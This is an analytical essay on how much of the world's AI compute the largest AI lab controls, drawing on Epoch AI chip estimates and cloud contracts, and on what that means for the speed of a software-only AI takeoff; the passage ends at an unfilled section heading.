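# The leading AI developer's share of world compute and the speed of a software-only takeoff

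## Software-only takeoff and the compute it runs on

A software-only takeoff is a rapid acceleration of AI progress that comes from automated research on AI software, while the stock of chips stays fixed or grows only at its ordinary rate. Many writers call it a software intelligence explosion. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), count almost everything except the hardware as software: the architecture of a neural network, the algorithm that trains it, the methods for getting good data, the later fine-tuning, and the "scaffolding", the ordinary programs around a model that let it browse the web or work alongside other models. They hold hardware constant because sceptics of an intelligence explosion had mostly argued that chips would take too long to improve, and they wanted to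 know whether progress could run away without better chips.

AI could also speed up the hardware side. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes the software loop from two others, in which AI improves chip technology or expands chip production. The software loop comes first mainly because it is quick. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

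There is less agreement on how strong the feedback must be to count as a takeoff. A research note by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, discusses the rival meanings of "recursive self-improvement". Some people apply the phrase to any feedback from models to better models, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for research with no humans involved. METR gave up on the phrase as a technical term and asked whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a similarly strict test, requiring progress to keep speeding up with both compute and human labor fixed. A takeoff in the looser sense could fail that test and still be dramatic. For example, research might jump to several times its present pace on the day of full automation and then gradually slow down.

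### How the loop turns

Suppose a developer trains a model that can do the work of an AI researcher, and runs many copies of it on its own chips. The copies propose changes to algorithms or data, write the code, run experiments and study the results. The developer uses the changes that help in its next model, or in how it runs the current one, so the same chips can now run more AI researchers, or better ones. These researchers then start on the next round of changes.

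A weak form of this loop already exists. Anthropic's own figures, cited by Chan and colleagues, show that AI systems did 1% of the company's research and development by themselves in March 2026, with people overseeing them only in broad terms, and 26% by August. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level a takeoff would need, though newer systems are probably getting close.

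Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show why the loop can speed up or fizzle out. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same hardware can run two AI researchers, who together write two papers a month. But the easy ideas are gone, so the next doubling needs more papers. If it needs three, the pair finish in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. If it needs six, they take three months, and progress is fizzling out. The workforce doubles in both cases, but ideas get harder to find more quickly in the second. Economists summarize the balance between the growing workforce and the growing difficulty in a single number, the returns to research effort (r). In the accelerating case, the doublings keep getting faster and the model reaches infinite progress within eight months, which is impossible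 on real chips.

The toy model allows only one kind of improvement, copies that take less compute to run. Real software also gains new capabilities. To cover both, modellers use the software level, usually written A, which is how much capability a developer gets from a unit of compute. A rises as algorithms, data and training methods improve. Eth and Davidson put capability gains on the same scale as efficiency gains by measuring their effect on research. A new capability "doubles" the software if it raises the AI systems' total cognitive output as much as doubling their efficiency would have.

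That conversion is hard to carry out. Chan and colleagues acknowledge it is unclear how A should weigh the two sorts of improvement against each other. Existing measurements also mostly track the compute needed to *train* a model of given ability, while the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on the compute needed to *run* one. Tadepalli objects more fundamentally to measuring research ability with a single number. If that worked, he argues, some sufficiently large crowd of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible, so he splits the effect into efficiency, which determines how much work a chip does on tasks AI can already perform, and capability, which determines which tasks those are.

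More chips increase the work done only on tasks that AI can do. In Tadepalli's model, as long as humans must do part of the research, their part sets a limit on total output that more compute cannot raise. An error in the estimate of compute would therefore matter most once AI can do nearly all of the research.

### Why it would start inside one company

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix and colleagues expect companies to use their most advanced future systems internally before anyone outside has access. Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025) collects recent examples of this from developers' own documents. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public release, and Anthropic gave its staff provisional versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during the late stages of its training. A company could also choose never to release a model.

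A company with a model that does AI research would have reasons to keep it internal. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), Kwon and Casper argue that automating scarce expertise, including AI development, gives a company an advantage too valuable to pass up. They conclude that companies have strong incentives to use their most capable systems internally for work too important or too risky to expose to outsiders. A model that does AI research is an extreme case because selling it to competitors would give them the means to catch up.

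None of this guarantees a long lead, because other firms can use the model for their own research once the developer releases it, and OpenAI released GPT-4 after only six months. But while the best research model stays private, the feedback loop can run only on chips that one developer controls, whether it owns them or, as OpenAI and Anthropic usually do, rents them. When Sam Altman announced OpenAI's goal of an automated research intern, he described it as running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, which is a large fleet for one company but still only one company's compute. Davidson and Houlden also consider a single developer in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In their scenario, the developer deploys the research-automating system internally, and its research compute then stays constant.

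### The two jobs that compute does in the loop

Running a trained model, called inference, takes chips, so a developer's inference capacity limits how many AI systems it can have working as researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that number for OpenAI, whose capacity they put at roughly 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which can stand for a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily capacity by this figure gives about 20 million AI researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction.

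The calculation assumes that expert-level AI systems would need about as much compute to run as today's models, but they may need far more. Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that an early system has to "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case 10 million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. The 10 trillion tokens are also OpenAI's whole capacity, including the part that serves ChatGPT users and other customers, so the figure measures the workforce OpenAI could field if it stopped serving them.

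Testing the researchers' ideas also takes chips. An experiment might train a small model with a new algorithm and compare it with one trained using the old algorithm. Davidson and Houlden therefore model software progress with two inputs, cognitive labor and experiment compute. Labor grows as software improves, because better software puts more or better researchers on the same chips. Experiment compute stays fixed, so each researcher's share of it keeps shrinking. Whether that would choke off a takeoff is disputed. Whitfill and Wu explain in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the answer depends on how far extra cognitive labor can make up for scarce experiments.

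A developer must also train the models it plans to release, and training the most powerful ones can occupy large data centers for months. Much of this capacity can later be used for other work. Eth and Davidson observe that the chips that trained a frontier model could then run copies of it, probably hundreds of thousands. Training and running a model also overlap. In some recent training methods, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed, so much of the training consists of running the model. How a lab divides its chips is therefore largely a management decision, and managers can change it much faster than anyone can build a data center.

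### A common unit

The usual unit for adding up the computing power of different AI chips is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, named after Nvidia's widely used H100. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, describes the conversion in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's largest AI developers* (2026). It divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. (8-bit arithmetic uses short, imprecise numbers, which suit neural networks well.) Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. For chips that lack 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit performance instead.

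H100e measures peak arithmetic, which is an imperfect guide to how many AI researchers a chip can run. In November 2026 Jason Li of Epoch AI reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown only 2.6-fold. New chips therefore seem to run more agents per H100e than old ones. A developer with unusually new chips might hold a larger share of the world's potential AI labor than of the world's H100e.

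### From the world's chips to one firm's research

Published figures often begin with the world total. What a takeoff runs on is a good deal smaller, and a short chain leads from one to the other:

**world AI compute × the developer's share × the fraction spent on research = research compute**

World AI compute includes only chips that are installed and operating, because chips in storage do no research. The developer's share, s, is the fraction of that total that one developer uses. Research compute is what the developer has left after serving its customers. It goes to experiments, training models for release, and internal AI labor, meaning the AI systems the developer runs to do its own research and engineering. The *Compute Forecast* that supplements the AI 2027 takeoff scenario similarly begins by projecting the global stock of AI compute and then dividing it among the leading companies.

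The numbers below are invented, and round, to show the arithmetic.

| Quantity | Invented proportion | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute | | 100 million H100e |
| One developer's compute | 10% of the world's | 10 million H100e |
| Research compute | 50% of the developer's | 5 million H100e |
| Experiments | 40% of research compute | 2 million H100e |
| Training of models for release | 20% of research compute | 1 million H100e |
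| Internal AI labor | 40% of research compute | 2 million H100e |

Of the world's 100 million H100e, this developer uses 2 million to run AI researchers. A modeller who starts from pooled compute treats the whole world's AI compute as if one developer could use it all. With the same proportions further down the table, this gives 20 million H100e of internal AI labor, ten times too many. If the modeller also ignores the compute that serves customers and treats all 100 million as research compute, the figure is 40 million, twenty times too many. The developer's 10% share is invented but plausible, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI at around 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025.

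A takeoff model that uses the world's compute where it should use one firm's can overstate the speed of takeoff. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, starting with ten AI researchers instead of one cuts the first doubling of efficiency from two months to about six days and shortens every later doubling by the same factor. In real research, people working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts and compete for experiments, so a tenfold error in compute need not produce a tenfold error in speed. It may produce no error in a model that never counts chips. Davidson and Houlden, for example, set the constants in their model from rates of progress, so the developer's absolute number of chips doesn't affect the result.

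Treating the world's compute as a single pool is also partly realistic. Laboratories learn from each other's results, so the software a leading developer starts with is based partly on experiments run on other developers' chips. A developer with enough money can also increase its own compute while the world's total stays fixed, by outbidding other users for existing chips.

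## Which compute counts as one developer's

Most leading AI developers do their research on chips they don't own. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracks, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and since 2026 also from SpaceX. OpenAI's share of compute is 10% to 15% by use, but would be close to zero if measured by ownership.

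Mixing the two definitions causes a different error, double counting. Anthropic rents some of Google's TPUs (Google's own AI chips). Crediting Google with all the chips it owns and Anthropic with all the chips it uses counts those TPUs twice.

### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

Epoch AI first estimates how many AI chips each designer has sold, then divides them among the buyers. Some chips are easy to place. Epoch AI assigns all TPUs made through 2025 to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon, which designs them, and all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese companies as a group.

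Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute and are harder to attribute to particular companies, because Nvidia rarely names its customers. It discloses that its largest cloud customers account for roughly half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's spending on equipment. It estimates that in 2025 about 21% of Nvidia's data-center revenue came from Microsoft, 13% from Meta, 9% each from Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% from Oracle. These companies probably pay 5% to 10% less per chip than smaller buyers, so Epoch AI raises their chip counts by 3% to 6%. For xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, it uses the capacity of the company's data centers instead of revenue.

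The remaining quarter or so of Nvidia's compute makes up most of the "Other" category. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of it, but dozens of "neoclouds", smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips, may own the majority. Neoclouds overlap with "sovereign AI" projects, which governments promote to build up national computing capacity but which companies generally own. These projects accounted for 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025. The "Other" category also includes Tesla, which reports 120,000 H100e of training capacity.

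"Other" covers so many owners that it probably includes no single company with compute comparable to Google's or Microsoft's. It could still include a good deal of compute that a leading lab uses, because Epoch AI counts rented chips under the company that rents them out.

The developer that uses a data center's chips may not own them. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI credits the chips to Oracle, which is reasonable for tracking ownership, but Oracle doesn't decide which of OpenAI's experiments run there.

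### A test for takeoff

For a software-only takeoff, compute should count as a developer's if the developer could move it to research within weeks. The early doublings in a takeoff might take only a few months, so chips that a developer can't redirect until a contract expires in three years would become available too late to matter. Chips that serve customers today can count, since the company could switch them to running AI researchers as soon as it was willing to lose the sales.

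The test therefore gives an upper limit on research compute. A company may use far less, and usually has good commercial reasons to.

Chips that a developer both owns and operates clearly count as its own, while chips it rents to someone else count toward the tenant until the contract ends. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which covers who uses chips rather than who owns them, follows nearly the same rule. It counts the compute available to each developer for AI research and for serving models, and subtracts whatever the parent company rents to outsiders. "Used" here means available, so a chip that sits idle for an afternoon still counts.

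### Long contracts and short ones

Capacity reserved on a long contract generally counts as the developer's too, since the developer decides what to run on it. The most direct evidence is Anthropic's IPO prospectus, which says the company runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic therefore already moves chips between serving customers and research, though it doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

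The prospectus also makes Anthropic's contracts unusually easy to compare.

| Supplier | Term | Early exit |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic can leave only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it |
| Google | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic can leave only if Google commits a material breach and fails to fix it |
| Broadcom (leased TPUs) | Five-year leases | Neither side can leave, except on default |
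| SpaceX | Into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic has committed to spending a minimum sum with Amazon and Google, and if it spends less, it must pay the difference. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains this clause for the Amazon contract. Moving chips from customers to research therefore wouldn't change what Anthropic pays for them. The company would lose the revenue those chips were earning, but that loss might seem small in a takeoff.

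The Broadcom leases fall between renting and owning. Epoch AI had expected Anthropic to buy TPUs outright in 2026, but the prospectus describes five-year equipment leases instead. Leased and purchased chips might appear quite differently in an ownership table, but they are nearly equivalent for takeoff because Anthropic controls them either way.

None of these suppliers is Anthropic's only one, and Anthropic has no general claim on their capacity. The closest thing to exclusivity is at one site, Amazon's Rainier campus, which Mint describes as dedicated to training and running Anthropic's models.

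"Non-cancelable" here mostly means that Anthropic must pay. It is less clear what compute the contracts guarantee Anthropic in return. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report, quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its compute could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated". Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic and develop competing models. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) adds that both companies can see Anthropic's pricing and commercial terms, which could influence how they allocate compute. If Anthropic's research suddenly accelerated, Google would have a strong motive to keep TPUs for itself. Anthropic could sue, but a lawsuit might well take longer than the takeoff.

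Less is known about OpenAI's contracts, partly because OpenAI filed for its own stock offering confidentially. It reportedly rents most of its compute under long-term agreements, and the research firm SemiAnalysis describes five years as typical, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI rents from Oracle and CoreWeave as well as Microsoft, so Microsoft evidently has no exclusive hold on it. OpenAI is Oracle's largest cloud customer, so losing its business would hurt Oracle, but we can infer little from that about either side's right to terminate. It seems reasonable to count OpenAI's reserved capacity as its own over a few weeks, though it is less clear how firmly OpenAI could hold that capacity if a supplier wanted to withdraw it.

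On-demand and other short-term rental is weaker still. A developer can put rented chips to work on research the day it gets them, so the chips it already has pass the test. Chips it only hopes to rent should not count, because other customers want them too and the price can rise. Short-term rental can still supply a large share of a developer's compute. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, a newsletter analysis of the updated prospectus, reports that Anthropic received $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, when its whole compute and infrastructure bill was $9.9 billion. Short-term compute costs Anthropic significantly more than comparable long-term compute, so it must have made up less than half of the capacity, though evidently still a large part.

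### Renting from a rival

SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI, develops AI and also rents compute to other developers. Before the merger, xAI was the only major stand-alone AI developer that owned most of the compute it used, mainly at its two Colossus data centers around Memphis. In May 2026 SpaceX began renting all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. It later agreed to rent capacity to Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute.

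SpaceX owns the chips that Anthropic rents from it, so an ownership table would credit them to SpaceX. Epoch AI subtracts them from the compute available to SpaceX's own lab, and the reallocation test gives the same answer. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reported that Anthropic planned to use the capacity primarily to serve Claude subscribers. Anthropic could make more compute available for research by shifting those machines to it, or by using them for customers and freeing other machines, with much the same result.

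But Anthropic may not keep these chips for long. SpaceX can give 90 days' notice on the first agreement from January 2027 and on the second from March, so Anthropic could lose all the chips between April and the end of June 2027. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traces the exit clause to SpaceX. Musk wrote that his company had asked for the short term, and SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models.

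It isn't clear that SpaceX has decided to take the capacity back. Musk said in November that SpaceX would be willing to do so but expected the opposite, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), which reported no known cancellation notice from either side.

A model of a takeoff at Anthropic should include the SpaceX chips at the start, because ninety days is much longer than the few weeks in the test. But ninety days is short compared with a takeoff that lasts a year, so the model should probably also have a version in which Anthropic loses the chips after about three months. In that version SpaceX's own lab gains the compute that Anthropic loses, and both changes narrow the gap between the two labs.

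### Models served on a partner's machines

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to other companies' models through their cloud platforms. When a business uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure, Microsoft runs the model on its own machines and charges the customer. Whether this compute belongs in OpenAI's total is debatable, and the same goes for Claude models on the partner platforms.

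Epoch AI counts the compute that cloud companies use to host a developer's models for Anthropic but not for OpenAI, because the two companies account for it differently. Anthropic pays for the machines, books all the revenue and gives the cloud company a cut. Before 2026, OpenAI didn't pay for the machines and booked only 20% of the revenue. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, it has received no share of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosts. Epoch AI thinks the choice could change a developer's total by 10% to 25%. The upper end is for OpenAI, because Microsoft's machines running OpenAI models might add up to a quarter to the fleet OpenAI rents directly. With the full 25% increase, a 12% share of the world's compute would become 15%.

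The lower end is for Anthropic, and it may be too low. Epoch AI derived it from the roughly $360 million that Anthropic paid its cloud partners in 2025 as their share of sales. Assuming the partners kept 20% to 40% of each sale, Epoch inferred that sales through them made up 20% to 25% of Anthropic's revenue. Because Anthropic used most of its compute for research, the machines serving these customers made up only about 10% of its compute.

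The prospectus has since given a direct figure for the sales. Reuters found that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and that the two companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar of those sales. The payments were about what Epoch AI had estimated, but the sales were twice its estimate.

A rough correction for inference hosted by cloud partners is possible. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic spent at most 44% of its compute bill on serving paying customers in the first half of 2025, and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. If sales through the clouds use as much compute per dollar as direct sales, partner-hosted inference took up to about 20% of Anthropic's compute in the first period and up to about 13% in the second, when 48% of revenue came through the clouds. That assumption could easily be off, since large cloud customers may use a different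 mix of models.

Bookkeeping is a reasonable way to settle who pays for compute, but not who controls it. Epoch AI acknowledges that a developer may be unable to move partner-hosted compute to research. OpenAI fairly clearly doesn't control the machines that Microsoft pays for and uses to run its own service. Anthropic's position is harder to judge, because paying for the machines may give it some say over them. But Amazon would have to answer to its own customers if Claude vanished from its platform, and it seems safer to exclude this compute for both companies until there is evidence that they can redirect it.

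### Labs inside a larger company

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs get most of their compute from their parent companies, which have many other uses for it. Both parents run recommender systems, the models that choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see. These models use a lot of compute and bring in a lot of money.

Meta owned roughly 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab had about half of the company's operating chips, with a "pretty rough" range of a third to four-fifths. Early in 2025, Meta said most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. It then hired heavily for the new lab, and Mark Zuckerberg promised the lab's researchers more compute per person than anyone else had.

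Meta had no cloud business in 2025, so no outside customers had a claim on the chips its AI lab wasn't using. Zuckerberg could have given the lab the chips that ran recommender systems within weeks, at some cost to an advertising business that brings in over $200 billion a year. The lab had about 5% of world compute at the time, but the company could have given it closer to 10%. The estimate of the developer's share therefore depends heavily on whether "the developer" means the lab or the whole company, whose management can overrule every other department.

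For Google the difference is larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around a quarter of the world's AI compute. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute served its Cloud business in 2025. Part of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for corporate customers, and the rest goes to outside companies that rent chips, Anthropic among them, and to serving models from other developers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work accounts for 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the internal half, which comes to 46% of the whole:

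**0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%**

Multiplying these fractions by Google's quarter of world compute gives very different shares, each of which could be called "Google's compute". This assumes that Google has installed about the same proportion of its chips as other owners.

| What counts | Fraction of Google's fleet | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Everything Google owns | 100% | 25% |
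| Everything except outside customers' rentals and other developers' models | about 68% | about 17% |
| DeepMind's research and all Gemini services | 46% | about 12% |
| DeepMind's work outside Google Cloud | about 29% | about 7% |

Epoch AI's range around the 46% estimate is 32% to 67%, which would put DeepMind at 8% to 17% of world compute. SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40% of Google's compute. Epoch AI finds that hard to reconcile with Google's own split, because adding consumer Gemini services could use up the half for internal use and leave nothing for advertising or search.

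If a takeoff began at Google, DeepMind would start with roughly the 12%, which includes the chips that serve Gemini users. It could have the 17% within weeks if Alphabet, Google's parent company, took compute away from its advertising, search and other products. The remaining 8% serves outside customers and other developers' models, and Anthropic already uses some of it for research.

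## How much of the world's AI compute the largest lab uses

OpenAI probably used more AI compute than any other lab at the end of 2025, though Google DeepMind may have had more. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100 chips, roughly 11% of the AI compute operating in the world. OpenAI's compute and the world total are both estimates, because OpenAI publishes the power capacity of its data centers but not the number of chips in them, and nobody has a count of the world's working AI chips.

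The 2025 figures below, in millions of H100e, come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and most of the 2024 figures come from the explorer's documentation. Epoch AI repeatedly samples each uncertain input from a range, and the 90% interval covers the middle 90% of the results.

| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
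| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The five labs in the table are all American, and the largest lab was almost certainly not Chinese. According to chipbriefing in *Weekly*, Chinese companies together had roughly 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, which is less than OpenAI alone had. A bigger gap in the table is the in-house AI work of Microsoft and Amazon, which Epoch AI knows little about but considers less mature than Google's or Meta's.

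### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its total capacity year by year. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by the company's finance chief, gives 0.2 gigawatts (GW) for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure into a number of chips.

Epoch AI first considers whether OpenAI's gigawatts refer to IT power, the most that the servers and networking equipment can draw, or to the power of the whole facility, which includes cooling. Technology companies usually quote IT power, and Epoch AI puts a 90% chance on OpenAI having done so. If OpenAI meant facility power, its fleet would come to just over 1 million H100e, which Epoch AI finds surprisingly low.

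Epoch AI next estimates which chips the power was running. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips, reportedly on multi-year contracts. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix Nvidia was selling, and that the older ones stayed in the fleet. It counts Nvidia's sales half a quarter to two quarters later to allow for installation time. The length of this delay affects the estimate because Nvidia was moving in 2025 from its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) to the more efficient Blackwell. If installation was slow, OpenAI had fewer Blackwells at the end of the year and got less computing out of the same power.

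A Hopper chip accounts for 1,275 watts of its server's power draw, and a GB200, the main Blackwell chip, accounts for 1,833 watts. Epoch AI adds about 14% for other IT equipment, which raises the figures to 1,453 and 2,090 watts.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about three Hoppers for every two Blackwells. A Hopper counts as one H100e and a GB200, which is a Blackwell chip, counts as 2.53, so five chips in that ratio supply 8.06 H100e. They draw about 8.5 kilowatts, which gives about 945 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, 1,900 megawatts would supply about 1.8 million H100e. The full model also includes older A100 chips and allows for errors in OpenAI's power figure, and its median is 1.74 million.

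Epoch AI is also unsure whether the 1.9 GW includes the machines Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, but thinks it probably doesn't. If those machines are included, the fleet that OpenAI itself controls could be up to a fifth smaller, at about 1.4 million H100e.

OpenAI's spending provides a separate check on estimates of its compute. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because spending rose fast during both years, Epoch AI estimates the annual rate at the end of each year and divides it by the price of a GPU-hour at the time. For the end of 2025 this gives 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. If spending grew smoothly over the two years, it would have reached about $24 billion a year by then. That is about $1.70 per H100e-hour, a believable price for long contracts.

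The agreement is reassuring because one method uses OpenAI's own disclosure and the other uses press reports about its bills. The methods agree less closely for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000. Epoch AI relies on the power method because OpenAI stated its capacity for the end of each year, whereas the spending totals need more assumptions to convert. Nvidia says in its annual report that "one AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue through the cloud companies it rents from. That company is almost certainly OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

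### How much compute the world had

This estimate of the world's AI compute starts from chip sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, using earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' estimates. By the end of 2025, these companies had sold or delivered about 20 million H100e. Some older chips will have failed or gone out of use, but this can't change the total much yet, because the stock tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old.

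Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, gives a lower total of 17.1 million H100e for the same date. This is probably not an independent count, because its figures for growth (3.3 times a year since 2022) and Nvidia's share (over 60%) also appear in Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's earlier count was "more than 15 million", so the lower total may come from an older edition of that data.

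How many of those chips were running is less certain. Nvidia and the others record a sale when they deliver the hardware, but the buyer may be a manufacturer that still has to build it into servers, which must then be delivered to a data center and connected. Epoch AI accounts for this delay by using total sales up to an earlier date. If installation takes one quarter, the compute operating at the end of 2025 was what had been sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e, or about 12 million if installation takes two quarters.

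There is little direct evidence on installation times. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to start earning money after delivery, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations for months in early 2025. A lag of about one quarter between delivery and use therefore seems a reasonable middle case, and two quarters seems slow for the end of 2025.

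Using one lag for every chip also tends to undercount the working stock. Suppose the total number of chips sold triples annually, and two-thirds of chips wait a year in storage while a third go into service at once. A modeller who applied the typical one-year delay to every chip would conclude that a third of all chips sold were running. The true share would be five-ninths, because a third of the past year's purchases, the largest so far, would also be running.

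### OpenAI's share

Dividing OpenAI's compute by each of the three world totals gives the following.

| World AI compute at the end of 2025 | OpenAI at 1.74 million | OpenAI across its 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million H100e (all chips sold) | 8.7% | 6–11% |
| 16 million H100e (one-quarter lag) | 10.9% | 8–14% |
| 12 million H100e (two-quarter lag) | 14.5% | 10–18% |

The top row understates OpenAI's share because it compares the company's working chips with a total that includes chips not yet installed. The other two rows range from 8% to 18%, but the ends of that range are unlikely. The share would reach 18% only if OpenAI's fleet were at the top of its estimated interval and everyone had been slow to install chips.

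Those two conditions are hard to meet together, because a longer lag shrinks the world's working stock but also means that fewer of OpenAI's chips were Blackwells. Epoch AI estimates that uncertainty about the lag could change its figure for OpenAI's computing power by a factor of 0.83 to 1.16. The low end presumably corresponds to the two-quarter lag, in which case OpenAI had about 1.44 million H100e out of 12 million, or 12% rather than 14.5%. The higher figure is still possible if OpenAI's suppliers installed chips faster than other buyers did. But a share of 11% or 12% fits both assumptions about the lag, and is a better central estimate than the midpoint of the table.

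Errors in the sales total matter about as much. If total sales were only 17.1 million H100e, Stanford HAI's figure, and the same four-fifths were running, OpenAI's share would be nearly 13%.

### Why DeepMind may have had more

Google does not publish a figure comparable to OpenAI's gigawatts, so Epoch AI starts from the chips Google owned at the end of 2025, about 3.7 million H100e of TPUs and 1.2 million of Nvidia chips. It estimates that 69% of this compute, or 3.4 million H100e, was operating, and attributes 46% of that to DeepMind's research and the Gemini services. That gives 1.58 million H100e, about 10% of a world total of 16 million. The previous section's figure of 12% was based on the assumption that Google had installed the same share of its chips as other owners had. Google's holdings grew about 3.7-fold in 2025, faster than the world's, so a larger share of them was probably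 still waiting to be installed.

DeepMind's 90% interval contains all of OpenAI's. The extra width comes mostly from guesswork about how Google divides its chips. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and each estimate is roughly lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), OpenAI had about a 60% chance of being ahead, which is too low to treat it as the established leader.

For a model of takeoff, the size of the largest lab's fleet may matter more than which lab owns it. That fleet is likely to be somewhat bigger than the best guess for any single lab, because the lab Epoch AI has underestimated most may turn out to be the largest. The same rough calculation, extended to Anthropic and Meta, puts the largest lab at about 1.9 million H100e, or 12% of 16 million.

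Google's accounts weakly support a high estimate of DeepMind's compute. In 2025 Alphabet spent $16.8 billion on "Alphabet-level activities", which are mostly shared AI research, while OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development. Google pays less for computing because it designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI infers that DeepMind's research alone may have used on the order of 1 million H100e, not counting any chips that serve Gemini. But Alphabet's figure also includes staff, legal costs and philanthropy, and nobody outside the company knows how much of it went to compute.

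Anthropic almost certainly had less compute than OpenAI, though how much less is unclear. The main source for Anthropic's capacity is a memo in which OpenAI, its rival, compared the two companies' compute for investors, as Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Epoch AI takes from this memo a figure of 1.4 GW for Anthropic at the end of 2025. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Its spending may have come late in the year, and its chips may have been cheaper. Epoch AI thinks about half of Anthropic's power ran Amazon's Trainium2, which supplies about 750 H100e per megawatt, compared with nearly 980 for Anthropic's other chips. Amazon's Rainier campus offers some independent evidence of Anthropic's capacity. It held about 470,000 H100e by the end of 2025,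 and Anthropic was renting many other chips elsewhere.

### How the share has changed since 2023

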